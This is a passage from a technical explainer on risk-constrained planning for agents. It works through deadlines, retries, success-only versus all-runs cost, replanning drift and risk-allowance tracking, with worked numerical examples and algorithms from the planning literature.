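The mixing argument relies on averaging over runs, so it does not apply to deadlines. Suppose the agent takes the shortcut in a share α of its runs and must reach the goal within a time limit with probability at least p. If the limit is between 5 and 19 steps, only successful shortcut runs meet it, and they make up 0.8α of all runs, which is at most 0.8. For any p above 0.8, the shortest possible limit is therefore 20 steps, the same as if the agent always took the safe route. At p = 0.8, the shortest possible limit drops to 5 steps. At p = 0.95, every mixture that takes the shortcut in up to a quarter of runs also achieves the 20-step limit, so the designer needs the same tie-breaking rule as for an agent that may quit.

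The fork exaggerates this exception because it has only two possible arrival times. When there are many routes of slightly different lengths, the highest achievable chance of arriving in time rises in small steps as the limit grows. At the shortest limit that meets the floor, this chance is therefore at or just above the floor, although some of the runs that miss the limit may still reach the goal later.

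### Tasks that allow another attempt

Suppose the shortcut has no dead end, and an agent that fails on it returns to the fork after 5 steps and can retry without limit. It needs 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, or 6.25 steps, and it eventually reaches the goal with probability one. The fastest policy then meets any required probability of success, so the requirement doesn't slow the agent down. With the dead end, the agent could use the shortcut in only a quarter of its runs, and 5% of all runs still failed.

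If the number of attempts is limited to n and each succeeds independently with probability q, the agent succeeds with probability

$$
1 - (1-q)^{n} .
$$

Repeating an unreliable attempt quickly raises the probability of success. With q = 0.6, three attempts give a 93.6% chance of success, just short of a 95% floor. Four attempts are enough for 95%, six for 99% and eight for 99.9%.

An agent with unlimited attempts also has a reason not to hurry too much, because every failure takes time. If an attempt takes t steps and succeeds with probability q, the expected time to success is t/q. Cutting an attempt from 5 steps to 3 reduces the expected time from 6.25 steps to 5 if the success probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If it falls to 0.4, the expected time rises to 7.5 steps, so the slower attempt is better. When time is short, hurrying can even make success more likely. In 12 steps, the agent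 can make two 5-step attempts at 0.8 each, which succeed with probability 0.96, or four 3-step attempts at 0.6 each, which succeed with probability 0.974.

These figures apply only if attempts fail independently of each other. If 40% of runs fail because a door is permanently locked, an agent that tries the door eight times still succeeds in only 60% of runs. Retries also help only if the failed attempt did no damage and the agent notices that it failed.

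The fastest acceptable policy can use up the permitted failure even when one option allows retries, if a faster option does not. Roche and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first costs 5, succeeds with probability 0.1 and can be repeated. The second costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but otherwise leads to a dead end. Repeating the first action until it works always succeeds, at an average cost of 50. If the required probability of success is 0.95, an agent that minimises average cost over all runs, including failures, can lower it to about 43.9 by taking the second action at the start of one run in eight. It then fails in 5% of runs, the most the requirement permits.

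### What makes haste dangerous

Haste is dangerous when the faster option makes an irreversible failure more likely and the agent does not bear the consequences. The gap between the required probability of success and the highest achievable one is then the rate of avoidable failure the agent may accept. At the fork, all 50 failures in 1,000 runs are avoidable. If even the safest policy failed in 4% of runs, only one percentage point of the permitted failure would be available for speed.

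The risk grows when a goal depends on several tasks all succeeding. An agent that uses up a 5% failure allowance on each of ten independent tasks completes all ten only about 60% of the time, although the safe route would have completed all ten every time. A designer who cares about the whole sequence therefore has to set the required probability of success for the sequence as a whole.

Errors in the model also matter more, because a policy that only just meets the floor has no margin for them. If the shortcut really succeeds 75% of the time instead of 80%, the quarter-share mixture succeeds in 93.75% of runs and falls below the floor. An agent that always takes the safe route would be unaffected.

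Schmid and colleagues conclude that minimising expected cost under such a constraint can lead a controller to fail deliberately, and that the formulation suits tasks that reset after each run and repeat indefinitely. In one of their examples, a fishery tries to catch as much as possible in 100 time steps while keeping at least 13 units of fish in the water throughout with probability 0.75. Below that level the stock almost never recovers. When a collapse looks likely, the optimal policy tries to catch whatever remains, because further depletion carries no penalty once a run has failed. It catches 130.13 units on average, compared with 121.69 for a method that penalises every step spent below the limit. The constraint allows the stock to collapse in a quarter of runs, although a real fishery cannot start again after a collapse.

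## How risk-taking changes with elapsed time and replanning

At the fork, the agent decides before its first step how much risk to take. In longer tasks it can decide again at every step, and a risk that is a bad choice early in a run may be the best choice in the same place later.

### Running late for a deadline

Under the deadline criterion, the option with the lowest expected time can be unacceptable. In the commuting example of Randour and colleagues, that option is driving, which takes 33 minutes on average. On one day in ten the traffic is heavy and the drive takes 71 minutes. On the other days it averages just under 29. An employee who has to arrive within 40 minutes on 95% of days therefore can't drive, and cycling always takes too long, at 45 minutes. The train gets the employee to work in 37 minutes if it is on time, which happens with probability 0.9. If it is late, the employee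 waits another 3 minutes, catches it with probability 0.9 and arrives after 40 minutes. Waiting for the train thus meets the limit on 99% of days.

An employee's choice of transport changes with the time left. With 45 minutes to go, the bicycle is certain to be on time. With 40 minutes, the train is on time with probability 0.99. With 35 minutes, only the car can be on time, so an employee who cares only about the deadline drives. In heavy traffic the car arrives 36 minutes late. The train would usually have been 2 minutes late, but both count as misses under the deadline criterion.

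The same indifference can turn a slight delay into a complete failure. Suppose that in one run in ten, the agent at the fork loses a step before it can leave. If the time limit is 20 steps, the delayed agent has 19 left, and the safe route would bring it to the goal one step late. Only the shortcut, with its 0.8 chance of success, can still get it there in time. An agent that always takes the safe route is on time in only 90% of runs, so it needs a limit of 21 steps to reach 95%. If it takes the shortcut in 62.5% of the delayed runs, the share that arrives within 20 steps is

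$$
0.9 + 0.1\times 0.625\times 0.8 \;=\; 0.95 .
$$

This second policy is better under the deadline criterion at p = 0.95, because its score is 20 instead of 21. To shorten the limit by one step, the agent sends 1.25% of all runs into the dead end. Those runs would otherwise have reached the goal one step late.

Once the deadline has passed, the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another. Randour and colleagues' planner adds the time used so far to the state but replaces every total above the limit with a single symbol, so it does not distinguish a run that is a minute over the limit from one that will never arrive.

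Timed games have the same structure. In *Thresholded Rewards*, McMillen and Veloso (2007) study decisions in which only the final result counts. They find that the best policy generally depends on both the steps remaining and the score so far. A football team losing by one goal in the last minute can send everyone forward, because losing by two is no worse.

A designer can limit risk-taking by minimizing the expected time as well as setting a deadline. Randour and colleagues consider an employee who must always get to work within 60 minutes and wants as low an expected time as possible. The deadline rules out driving, which can take 71 minutes, and waiting indefinitely for a train. The best policy is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This takes at most 58 minutes and averages about 37.3, compared with 45 for cycling from the start. After each delay, the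 employee has the same options but less time to recover from another delay.

Delays can also be informative. In a harder version of the example, a strike may have stopped the trains or an accident may have blocked the highway, and the employee isn't told. The employee wants a 95% chance of arriving within 40 minutes if there is no strike, 50 minutes if there is only a strike, and 75 minutes if there are both. In Randour and colleagues' solution, the employee waits for the train at most twice, then runs home and drives, leaving the highway for a longer road only after failing twice to make progress. This policy meets each limit with a probability of at least 97%. The employee gives up on the train partly because time is short and partly because two missing trains suggest a strike.

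### On-time arrival in transport

Transport researchers usually approach this problem by fixing a travel-time budget and looking for the policy with the highest probability of arriving within it. They call this the *stochastic on-time arrival problem*. Solving it for every budget also solves the original problem, since the deadline criterion is the smallest budget for which that probability reaches p. According to *Stochastic on-time arrival problem in transit networks* (2018), which extends the problem to public transport, the vast majority of earlier studies instead minimized expected travel time.

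*Pruning Techniques for the Stochastic on-time Arrival Problem* (2014) describes a policy for on-time arrival as a set of instructions that determines the route from each junction according to the travel time already used. A single route chosen before departure is worse than such a policy unless travel times are certain. In that case, as *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (2014) points out, the problem becomes the ordinary shortest path problem.

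*Robust adaptive strategies for the guidance of users in road networks* (2016) gives a numerical example on a small road network. In one setting of the model, a driver needs a budget of 49 time units to arrive on time with probability 0.60, and with a budget of 60 the probability is 0.99. The best turn at one junction also changes when the budget exceeds 56 units. Above that threshold, the driver goes to a junction that leaves two ways to continue, rather than one with a single road onward, where one closure would ruin the plan.

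Whether a late driver should gamble depends on how much lateness matters. Flajolet, Blandin and Jaillet (2014), in *Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty*, allow the designer to choose a function f of the time left on arrival, t, which is negative if the driver is late. The policy maximises the expected value of f. They give three examples:

| Function | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| f(t) = 1 if t ≥ 0, otherwise 0 | maximises the probability of being on time |
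| f(t) = t if t ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | minimises the expected lateness |
| f(t) = −\|t\| | minimises the expected gap from the target time, early or late |

At the fork, a delayed agent with 19 steps left takes the shortcut under the first function. Under the second, it takes the safe route and arrives one step late, because any chance of a dead end makes the expected lateness infinite. The second function removes the incentive to gamble but brings back the extreme caution of minimising expected time. Flajolet and colleagues mention a 2012 compromise by Xu and others that minimises expected cost while limiting the probability of exceeding the budget.

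### Gambling late to lower the average

With success-only time there is no deadline, but the time already used still affects the best choice. An example from Roche and colleagues shows this. It offers a choice between a repeatable action, here called the slow retry (cost 5, success probability 0.1), and one that risks a dead end, here called the fast gamble (cost 1, success probability 0.6). The success floor here is 0.8.

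Consider first an agent that pays no attention to how often it has tried. In every round it gambles with the same probability x, so its probability of success is

$$
P(x) \;=\; \frac{0.1 + 0.5x}{0.1 + 0.9x} .
$$

This equals 0.8 when x is 1/11. The agent then averages 4.5 unsuccessful retries, which cost 22.5, and the final action of a successful run costs 3.5 on average, so the success-only cost is 26.0.

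An agent can do better by counting its retries. If it retries up to k times and then gambles, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.4\times 0.9^{k}$, which is about 0.787 for k = 6 and 0.809 for k = 7. If it chooses randomly between these limits before each run, with a 41% chance of six and a 59% chance of seven, its probability of success is 0.8 and its success-only cost is 23.4.

| Policy | Probability of success | Success-only cost | All-runs cost |
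|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Gamble at the start of half the runs, always retry in the others | 0.8 | 31.6 | 25.5 |
| Gamble with probability 1/11 in every round | 0.8 | 26.0 | 25.5 |
| Gamble after six or seven retries | 0.8 | 23.4 | 25.5 |

The last three policies fail equally often and have identical all-runs costs. An all-runs average includes the cost of past retries whether or not the run succeeds, so the agent can ignore it as a sunk cost. But a success-only average includes that cost only if the run goes on to succeed. A run that has already cost 30 would add a high cost to this average if it succeeded. Losing it therefore does less harm to the average than losing a run that has just begun, so the agent takes its risks in runs that are going badly.

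Roche and colleagues prove that the accumulated cost is the only part of the past that matters, so two runs that have reached the same state at the same cost can be treated alike. They also prove that in some of these problems no policy based on the state alone is optimal, even one that chooses at random.

In their benchmark tests, the advantage was clearest when risks were high. On Triangle Tireworld grids with 25 rows and a 50% chance of a flat tyre after each move, their planner cut success-only cost by up to 28% compared with the safest policy. A planner that used a failure penalty and ignored accumulated cost cut it by at most 4%. Roche and colleagues attribute this to high risk leaving few good policies that ignore accumulated cost. As in the earlier Tireworld comparison, part of the gap may come from the planners' different objectives.

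The pattern reverses when the agent maximises a reward instead of minimising a cost. In an example by Baier and colleagues, half the runs are certain to succeed with a fixed reward r. In the other half, the agent can repeatedly take an even gamble between gaining 1 and failing, or stop and succeed with the reward it has. To maximise the average reward of successful runs, it should gamble r + 2 times and then stop. It therefore takes risks until its reward is well above the average, whereas the agent with the slow retry takes risks only once it is late. In both cases the agent risks failure on the runs that would worsen the average.

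### When failing is better than arriving late

A successful run that takes longer than average raises the average time, so the agent on the safe route lowered its average by abandoning delayed runs. Without a required probability of success, it would abandon every such run.

The floor makes the agent more patient, because each success helps to meet it. Roche and colleagues' planner handles this by giving each run a score when it ends, with lower scores being better. A failed run scores 0 and a successful run of cost C scores

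$$
C - \Lambda, \qquad \Lambda = S + \mu ,
$$

where S is the success-only cost of the best policy and μ is the price of reliability, set just high enough to meet the floor. If a success costs less than Λ, its score is negative and the agent prefers it to failure. If it costs more than Λ, the agent prefers to fail.

The same score determines when to gamble. Let r be the cost so far and let G = Λ − r. Gambling now is worth 0.6(G − 1) to the agent. Retrying once more and then gambling is worth

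$$
0.1\,(G-5) + 0.9\times 0.6\,(G-6) ,
$$

which is higher only if G is above 78.5. With a floor of 0.8, Λ is 108.5, so the two options tie when r is 30, after six retries. None of the agent's successes costs more than 36, which is far below 108.5. In this example, then, the agent accepts more risk as time passes but never actually prefers to fail.

It does so if an option to quit replaces the gamble. The agent can then retry safely without limit and is certain to succeed eventually, at an average cost of 50. With a floor of 0.8, it quits after 15 or 16 attempts. A success on the sixteenth attempt costs 80, which is also the value of Λ, and a success on the seventeenth would cost 85. Abandoning a fifth of its runs lowers the agent's success-only cost to about 30.9. Without a floor, it would quit after one attempt, succeeding in 10% of runs at a cost of 5.

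Even without the option to quit, an agent past the point Λ still scores best by failing, so it will take whatever action is most likely to lead to a dead end. It may not need a dead end in Roche and colleagues' model, because each run has a total budget, such as a battery's capacity, and exceeding it counts as a failure. The agent can waste time until the budget runs out.

All-runs time creates no such preference for failing late. When a run is close to the goal, failing saves little time, however long the run has already lasted.

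### What the floor promises during a run

An agent that can change its plan on the way also has to decide what the floor requires of the rest of the run. In the example with the slow retry and a floor of 0.8, half of all runs succeed before the agent gambles. The other half reach the gamble, where their chance of success is only 0.6. The policy still meets the floor, because

$$
0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times 0.6 \;=\; 0.8 .
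$$

Wang and Gros (2021) prove the general version of this in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*. They study controllers that must keep a system within safe limits for a whole mission with at least a given probability. If the plan meets this requirement at the start, then at any later time the average chance of completing the rest of the mission safely also meets it, where the average is over all runs and failed runs count as zero. The chance in a particular run may be much lower, because bad luck can put the system in a dangerous state.

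Problems arise when an agent applies the original floor afresh each time it replans. For example, a journey might have ten forks in a row, each with the same safe route and shortcut, and a floor of 0.95 for the whole journey. At the first fork, an agent that minimises all-runs time plans to take the shortcut with probability 0.25 and the safe route at every later fork. This plan succeeds with probability 0.95 and uses all the permitted failure probability at the first fork, because an early failure saves the most time.

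At the second fork the agent plans again. It has not failed so far, and the floor of 0.95 now applies only to the nine remaining forks, so it can again take a shortcut with probability 0.25. The same happens at every fork. Each plan meets the floor when the agent makes it, so a designer who checked each plan separately would find nothing wrong. But the agent completes the journey only about 60% of the time, as with ten separate tasks that each have a floor of 0.95. With twenty forks, it would do so about 36% of the time.

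Forgetting the past can also make an agent too cautious. Suppose the agent with the slow retry replans after every attempt and resets both the elapsed time and the required probability of success. Its plan is always to retry six or seven times and then gamble, so it always retries and never gambles. It succeeds in every run, but its average time is 50 instead of 23.4. Whether this kind of replanning makes an agent reckless or too cautious depends on whether its plan puts the risk first or last.

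When the agent minimises all-runs time, a fixed penalty for failure avoids both kinds of drift, because the penalty is the same at every replan and the agent has nothing to remember. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) makes a similar distinction. Ordinary step-by-step planning works if the penalty for violations can be averaged step by step along with the rest of the objective. A hard floor on the probability of success for the whole mission can't be handled this way, so the planner has to add information to the state.

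### Carrying the remaining permitted failure

A simple way to stop the agent from overspending is to divide the permitted failure among the steps in advance. For a mission of N steps with a floor of p, it is enough for each step to be safe with probability

$$
1 - \frac{1-p}{N} .
$$

If the allowed failure probability is divided evenly over 100 steps, a required success probability of 0.95 becomes 0.9995 per step. Wang and Gros consider this far too strict for long missions because it ignores how failures cluster. A vehicle that drifts out of its lane may stay out for ten steps, and the calculation counts that one failure ten times. The agent then gives up speed to be safer than the requirement.

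Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one. When the agent replans, it first works out the chance of success that its old plan still has from the present state. The new plan must keep at least a share γ of that chance. If the first plan succeeds with probability $S_0$, the whole run succeeds with probability at least

$$
S_0 \times \gamma_1 \times \gamma_2 \times \cdots \times \gamma_n
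$$

after n replans. An agent that starts with a perfectly safe plan and replans ten times can set every γ to about 0.995 and still meet a floor of 0.95. If it sets them to 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.60, as in the example with ten forks. The rule also never leaves the agent without an acceptable plan, since it can always keep the old one. Its weakness is that the discounts are set in advance. If the agent has no use for its discount at one replan, it can't save it for a later one.

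*A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) removes this limitation by including the probability of failure still allowed, q, in the state. It starts at one minus the required probability of success. The agent may raise q after some events and lower it after others, as long as its expected next value equals its current value, which makes q a *martingale*. It must stay between 0 and 1, and must equal 1 in every run that ends in failure. Since the expected value of q never changes, the probability of failure cannot exceed q's starting value.

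At the fork with a floor of 0.95, q starts at 0.05. If the agent draws the shortcut, which happens with probability 0.25, q rises to 0.2, the shortcut's chance of failure. If it draws the safe route, q falls to 0. The average is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.05, as required. A run that takes the shortcut ends with q at 1 if it hits the dead end and at 0 if it gets through.

In the journey with ten forks, every run that survives the shortcut at the first fork therefore has q = 0 and must take the safe route from then on. The journey succeeds with probability 0.95 no matter how often the agent replans.

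If the agent takes less risk than it is allowed, it keeps the rest. Suppose an action fails with probability f, and the agent carries the same allowance q′ in every run that survives. Then

$$
q = f + (1-f)\,q' , \qquad\text{so}\qquad q' = \frac{q-f}{1-f} .
$$

An agent with q = 0.05 that takes a 2% risk and survives has about 0.031 left.

The allowance, q, can also grow during a run. In the example with the slow retry, q starts at 0.2. When a run succeeds, the agent can pass its unused allowance on to the runs that are still going. After one unsuccessful retry, q is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. By the time the agent gambles, half of all runs have succeeded and q averages 0.4 over the rest, which equals the gamble's chance of failure. To minimise success-only cost, the agent has to track both the allowance, which determines how much risk it may still take, and the accumulated cost, which determines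 whether the run is worth risking.

Huynh and colleagues find two limits on q that depend on the agent's current state. It can never fall below the failure probability of the safest policy from that state, because no plan could meet a lower q. Once q reaches the failure probability of the policy the agent would follow without any constraint, the agent can ignore the constraint for the rest of the run.

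Huynh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to cross a cluttered area while random disturbances pushed it off course. The objective combined energy use with a large reward for reaching the goal. Without a limit on collisions, the robot took narrow corridors between the obstacles and collided in about 49% of 2,000 runs. The safest policy went around the obstacles and never collided, but it scored much worse on the objective on average. When collisions were allowed in 40% of runs, the robot collided in around 40% of 5,000 runs, and collision rates also stayed close to the lower limits tested. The robot again took nearly all the risk it was allowed, but it did not exceed the limit by failing to count risk it had already taken. However, the simulated robot moved according to the same model that the planner used, so the test does not show how well the method keeps track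 of risk when the planner's risk estimates are wrong.

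## Computing the fastest policy that meets the floor

The fork has only two routes, so a few lines of arithmetic give the best policy. A realistic task has too many policies to compare one by one. With 1,000 states and two actions in each, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to assign one action to every state, and many more policies that also depend on elapsed time. Efficient methods avoid this enumeration, and which one applies depends on how the designer measures time.

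### A linear program for all-runs time

All-runs time is the easiest case. A *linear program* minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard software can solve very large ones. Here each variable x(s, a) is the expected number of times per run that the agent takes action a in state s. With c(s, a) as the time an action takes and T(s, a, s′) as the probability that it leads to s′, the program is

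$$
\min_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a)
$$

subject to

$$
\sum_{a} x(s,a) \;=\; \mathbf{1}[s=s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} T(s',a',s)\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s ,
$$

$$
\sum_{s,a} T(s,a,\text{goal})\,x(s,a) \;\ge\; p .
$$

The first sum is the all-runs time. Each state other than goals and dead ends has one equation, which requires the agent to leave the state as often as it enters it, counting the start of the run as one entry into $s_0$. The last line is the success floor. A run can enter the goal only once, so the expected number of entries is the probability of success.

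If each route at the fork counts as a single action, the program has two variables. It minimises $20x_{\text{safe}} + 5x_{\text{short}}$ subject to $x_{\text{safe}} + x_{\text{short}} = 1$ and $x_{\text{safe}} + 0.8x_{\text{short}} \ge 0.95$. The solution is $x_{\text{safe}} = 0.75$ and $x_{\text{short}} = 0.25$, with an all-runs time of 16.25 steps. Solvers usually also report how fast the optimum changes as a constraint tightens. For the floor, this rate is 75 steps per unit of probability, as found earlier.

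The program is more useful when a task contains loops. In the earlier choice between the slow retry (cost 5, success probability 0.1) and the fast gamble (cost 1, success probability 0.6), nine retries in ten bring the agent back to the same state, so the flow equation is

$$
x_{\text{retry}} + x_{\text{gamble}} = 1 + 0.9\,x_{\text{retry}} .
$$

With a floor of 0.8, the fastest solution averages 5 retries and 0.5 gambles per run, with an average time of 25.5. The planner turns these numbers into a policy by dividing the average count of each action in a state by the total for that state, so the agent gambles with probability 0.5 / 5.5 = 1/11 whenever it has the choice. The resulting policy depends only on the current state but may choose actions at random.

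A planner can add a failure penalty within this framework because the expected number of entries into dead ends is also a weighted sum of the variables. Runs that never end need separate treatment, since their visit counts are infinite. Otsubo lets the agent declare a run failed, after which time no longer counts. The agent may do this only where it can avoid the goal from then on, and it is penalized if it reaches the goal anyway.

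Large problems can have too many states to list. Roche and colleagues describe i-dual, a 2017 method that solves the same kind of program without listing every state. It uses heuristic search, which chooses the states to examine using estimates of the remaining cost. Trevizan and colleagues, who minimise cost only among the safest policies, report solving problems up to ten times faster than earlier methods.

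### Why success-only time needs a larger model

The linear program can't minimise success-only time, because expected visits don't determine that time. Three policies in the retry example had success-only times of 31.6, 26.0 and 23.4. All three average 5 retries and 0.5 gambles per run, so the program assigns them the same value. They differ only in which runs contain the retries, and success-only time depends on that.

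Roche and colleagues solve this by adding the cost so far, r, to the state. A single state s becomes a series of states (s, 0), (s, 1), (s, 2) and so on, up to the run's total budget B. When a run reaches the goal, the model charges its entire cost at once. When a run fails or exceeds the budget, the model charges nothing. The planner can then calculate

$$
V(\pi) \;=\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\,\text{cost of the run if it succeeds, otherwise } 0\,]
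$$

from visit counts in the larger model. The success-only time is V divided by the probability of success, P.

Every action has a positive whole-number cost, so r rises with every action and no run can visit the same enlarged state twice. The agent can therefore make all its random choices before the run starts, so any policy that chooses at random along the way is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic policies. As in the mixing argument, Roche and colleagues need to mix at most two deterministic policies to reach the optimum.

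### Turning the ratio into a series of simpler problems

Minimising V / P is still not a linear problem, because P changes with the policy. *Dinkelbach's method*, published in 1967, replaces it with a series of problems that are linear. It starts from a guess Ŝ for the best success-only time and looks for the mixture that meets the floor and has the lowest value of

$$
V - \hat{S}\,P .
$$

If the lowest value is negative, the mixture that attains it has V / P below Ŝ, so the guess was too high and the planner uses that V / P as the next guess. If the lowest value is zero, no acceptable mixture has V / P below Ŝ, so Ŝ is the answer.

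At the fork, the safe route has V = 20 and P = 1. The shortcut has V = 0.8 × 5 = 4 and P = 0.8. A natural first guess is 20, the time of the safe route, which gives the safe route a score of 20 − 20 = 0 and the shortcut a score of 4 − 16 = −12. The planner wants as much of the shortcut as the floor allows, which is a quarter of the runs. This mixture has V = 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16 and P = 0.95, so the next guess is

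$$
\hat{S} \;=\; \frac{16}{0.95} \;\approx\; 16.84 .
$$

With this guess, the safe route scores 3.16 and the shortcut scores −9.47. The quarter-share mixture is again the best acceptable one. Its score is 0.75 × 3.16 − 0.25 × 9.47 = 0, so 16.84 is optimal.

| Guess Ŝ | Score of the safe route | Score of the shortcut | Best mixture within the floor | Its success-only time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −12 | 25% shortcut | 16.84 |
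| 16.84 | 3.16 | −9.47 | 25% shortcut | 16.84 |

Roche and colleagues use the budget B as the first guess instead, since no successful run can cost more. If B were 100, the planner would value success so highly that it would choose the safe route for every run. The second guess would then be 20, and the calculation would continue as in the table.

Starting from a guess of 20, the fork needs only one update because the floor already binds at that guess. A lower guess makes success less valuable, so the best mixture still fails as often as the floor allows. Its probability of success stays at p, and the fastest mixture at that probability doesn't change. More updates are needed only while the best mixture succeeds more often than the floor requires.

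### Pricing the floor and working backwards

With two routes, the planner can find the best mixture by inspection. In general there are too many policies to list, so Roche and colleagues replace the floor with a price μ on success. For a given guess and price, they look for the single policy with the lowest value of

$$
V - \Lambda P , \qquad \Lambda = \hat{S} + \mu .
$$

If this policy succeeds less often than the floor requires, the algorithm raises μ, and otherwise it lowers μ. It repeatedly halves the interval to find the value of μ where the best policy switches from too risky to safe enough. At the fork with a guess of 20, this happens at μ = 60, where the safe route scores 20 − 80 = −60 and the shortcut scores 4 − 0.8 × 80 = −60. The planner finds the shortcut just below that value and the safe route just above it.

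The optimal mixture combines the two policies on either side of the switch. The riskier one gets the share $\alpha^{*}$ derived in the mixing argument, and at the fork $\alpha^{*} = 0.25$. The paper's formula is correct, but its pseudocode gives this share to the safer policy. Copying the pseudocode would send three quarters of the runs down the shortcut and give a success probability of 0.85 instead of 0.95.

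The remaining task is to find the best single policy for a given Λ. Because r always rises, the planner can start from the highest values of r and work down, and whenever it evaluates a state it already knows the value of every state that could follow. In the retry example with a floor of 0.8, a success at cost C scores C − 108.5 and a failure scores 0. The planner compares the two actions at each cost:

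| Cost so far | Score if it gambles now | Score if it retries and then acts optimally | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | −43.5 | −43.3 | gamble |
| 30 | −46.5 | −46.5 | either |
| 25 | −49.5 | −49.7 | retry |
| 20 | −52.5 | −53.1 | retry |

For example, the score for retrying at 25 is 0.1 × (30 − 108.5) + 0.9 × (−46.5), where −46.5 comes from the row above. The tie at 30 produces the two policies in the mixture, one with six retries and one with seven.

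One backward pass takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the budget. The planner repeats the pass for each trade-off weight it tries, and repeats that search for each guess. Roche and colleagues report that few guesses are needed in practice. The result is exact among policies that respect the budget. A tight budget can exclude a better policy, because the planner counts a run as a failure if it would have succeeded only after the budget ran out.

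### Deadlines and their complexity

The deadline criterion also requires the state to include elapsed time. Randour and colleagues fix a time limit ℓ and ask whether some policy reaches the goal within it with probability at least p. They make ℓ + 2 copies of each state, one for each elapsed time from 0 to ℓ and one for all later times. Reaching the goal on time then means reaching a copy of the goal with an elapsed time of at most ℓ, so the task reduces to the simpler problem of maximising the probability of reaching those copies.

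To find the shortest limit, the planner can count the time remaining instead. Let $P^{*}_{n}(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the goal from s within n steps. It is 1 at the goal, 0 if n is negative, and otherwise

$$
P^{*}_{n}(s) \;=\; \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, P^{*}_{\,n-c(s,a)}(s') .
$$

The planner calculates this for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the value at the starting state reaches p. At the fork, the value is 0 up to n = 4, 0.8 from 5 to 19, and 1 from 20 onwards, so the shortest limit for a floor of 0.95 is 20. In the retry example, the value rises to 0.6 at n = 1, when there is only time to gamble, and to 0.64 at n = 6, when there is time for one retry first. It is 0.787 at n = 31 and 0.809 at n = 36, so the shortest limit for a floor of 0.8 is 36. The agent meets that floor by retrying up to seven times before gambling.

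The running time of this method is *pseudo-polynomial*: it grows with the numerical value of the time limit, not just with its number of digits. A limit of 1,000,000 has seven digits but may require a million copies of every state. In the commuting example, a 40-minute limit requires 42 copies if the planner counts minutes and 2,402 if it counts seconds. Rounding every duration up to a coarser unit reduces the number of copies. Any plan that meets the limit with the rounded durations also meets it with the real ones, although the planner may miss a faster one.

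A much better exact algorithm probably doesn't exist. Randour and colleagues cite a proof that the deadline problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve such problems. Minimising ordinary expected time takes only polynomial time, and an optimal policy needs no memory of the past. Under a deadline, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the length of the problem's description.

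In practice a planner may not need to examine every copy. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning*, explore outwards from the start and keep two bounds on the highest achievable probability of success. The lower bound is computed as if every unexplored state led to failure, and the upper bound as if every unexplored state led to the goal, except those from which the goal is known to be unreachable. If the lower bound reaches p, an acceptable policy exists and the search can stop. If the upper bound falls below p, none exists. The planner can also discard any state from which even the luckiest run would exceed the remaining budget.

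Steinmetz and colleagues tested variants of this search on 1,089 problems. Stopping early increased the share of problems solved by 8% for a required probability of 0.2 and by 7% for 0.9. Finding the shortest deadline requires repeating the search with different budgets.

### Otsubo's game

Otsubo reaches the two-policy mixture differently, by treating the problem as a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The agent chooses a policy to minimize its score, and an imaginary opponent then scores that policy on either time or failure, whichever gives the higher score. A policy that does badly on either measure therefore loses.

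To make the two scores comparable, Otsubo picks a target c for the success-only time. With a permitted failure of ε, the time score is V and the failure score is

$$
\frac{c\,(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon} \times (\text{probability of failure}) .
$$

The agent meets the target if it can keep both scores at or below c(1 − ε). At the fork, with ε = 0.05 and c = 16.84, this limit is 16:

| Policy | Time score | Failure score | Score the opponent chooses |
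|---|---|---|---|
| Always the safe route | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Shortcut in 25% of runs | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Always the shortcut | 4 | 64 | 64 |

Only the mixture meets the limit. If c were 15, the limit would fall to 14.25, but the agent could get no lower than about 15.6, so no policy would meet it. The lowest achievable target is 16.84, which matches the result of Dinkelbach's method. For success-only time, Otsubo also repeats the search for smaller values of ε and keeps the lowest target, because the best policy may fail less often than permitted.

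Otsubo's method can also minimise all-runs time. In his robot simulation, hitting an obstacle and hitting the surrounding wall at first had the same cost. The all-runs policy hit the wall in 250 of 100,000 runs, and the success-only policy in 279. When he raised the cost of hitting the wall from 1 to 100, the all-runs policy stopped hitting it, but its obstacle collisions rose from 2,764 to 3,083, so it failed slightly more often overall. The success-only policy still hit the wall 264 times because it ignores the cost of failed runs. Under a single limit on all failures, raising the cost of one kind of failure can lead the agent to replace it with another.

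### Faster methods that give up exactness

Someone short of computing time may prefer a good policy now to the best one later. According to Roche and colleagues, Hong and colleagues (2021) designed a heuristic search for this purpose and applied it to aircraft routing. The search quickly finds a conservative plan that meets the limit on failure, then uses any remaining time to look for more efficient plans, so an operator who interrupts it early gets an acceptable plan that is slower than necessary. Hong and colleagues minimise total cost over all runs up to a fixed horizon and stop counting when a run enters an undesirable state, so an early failure still lowers the average.

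Another approach avoids constraints altogether by rewarding success. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2025), in *Compromis entre sécurité et efficacité*, build on a criterion called GUBS, which Freire and Delgado proposed in 2017. Each run gets a utility u(C) that falls as its cost C rises, plus a bonus K if it reaches the goal. A failed run gets only the minimum utility, $U_{\min}$. They prove that every optimal policy meets the floor if K is greater than

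$$
\frac{p\,(U_E - U_{\min}) - P^{*}\,(U_L - U_{\min})}{P^{*} - p} .
$$

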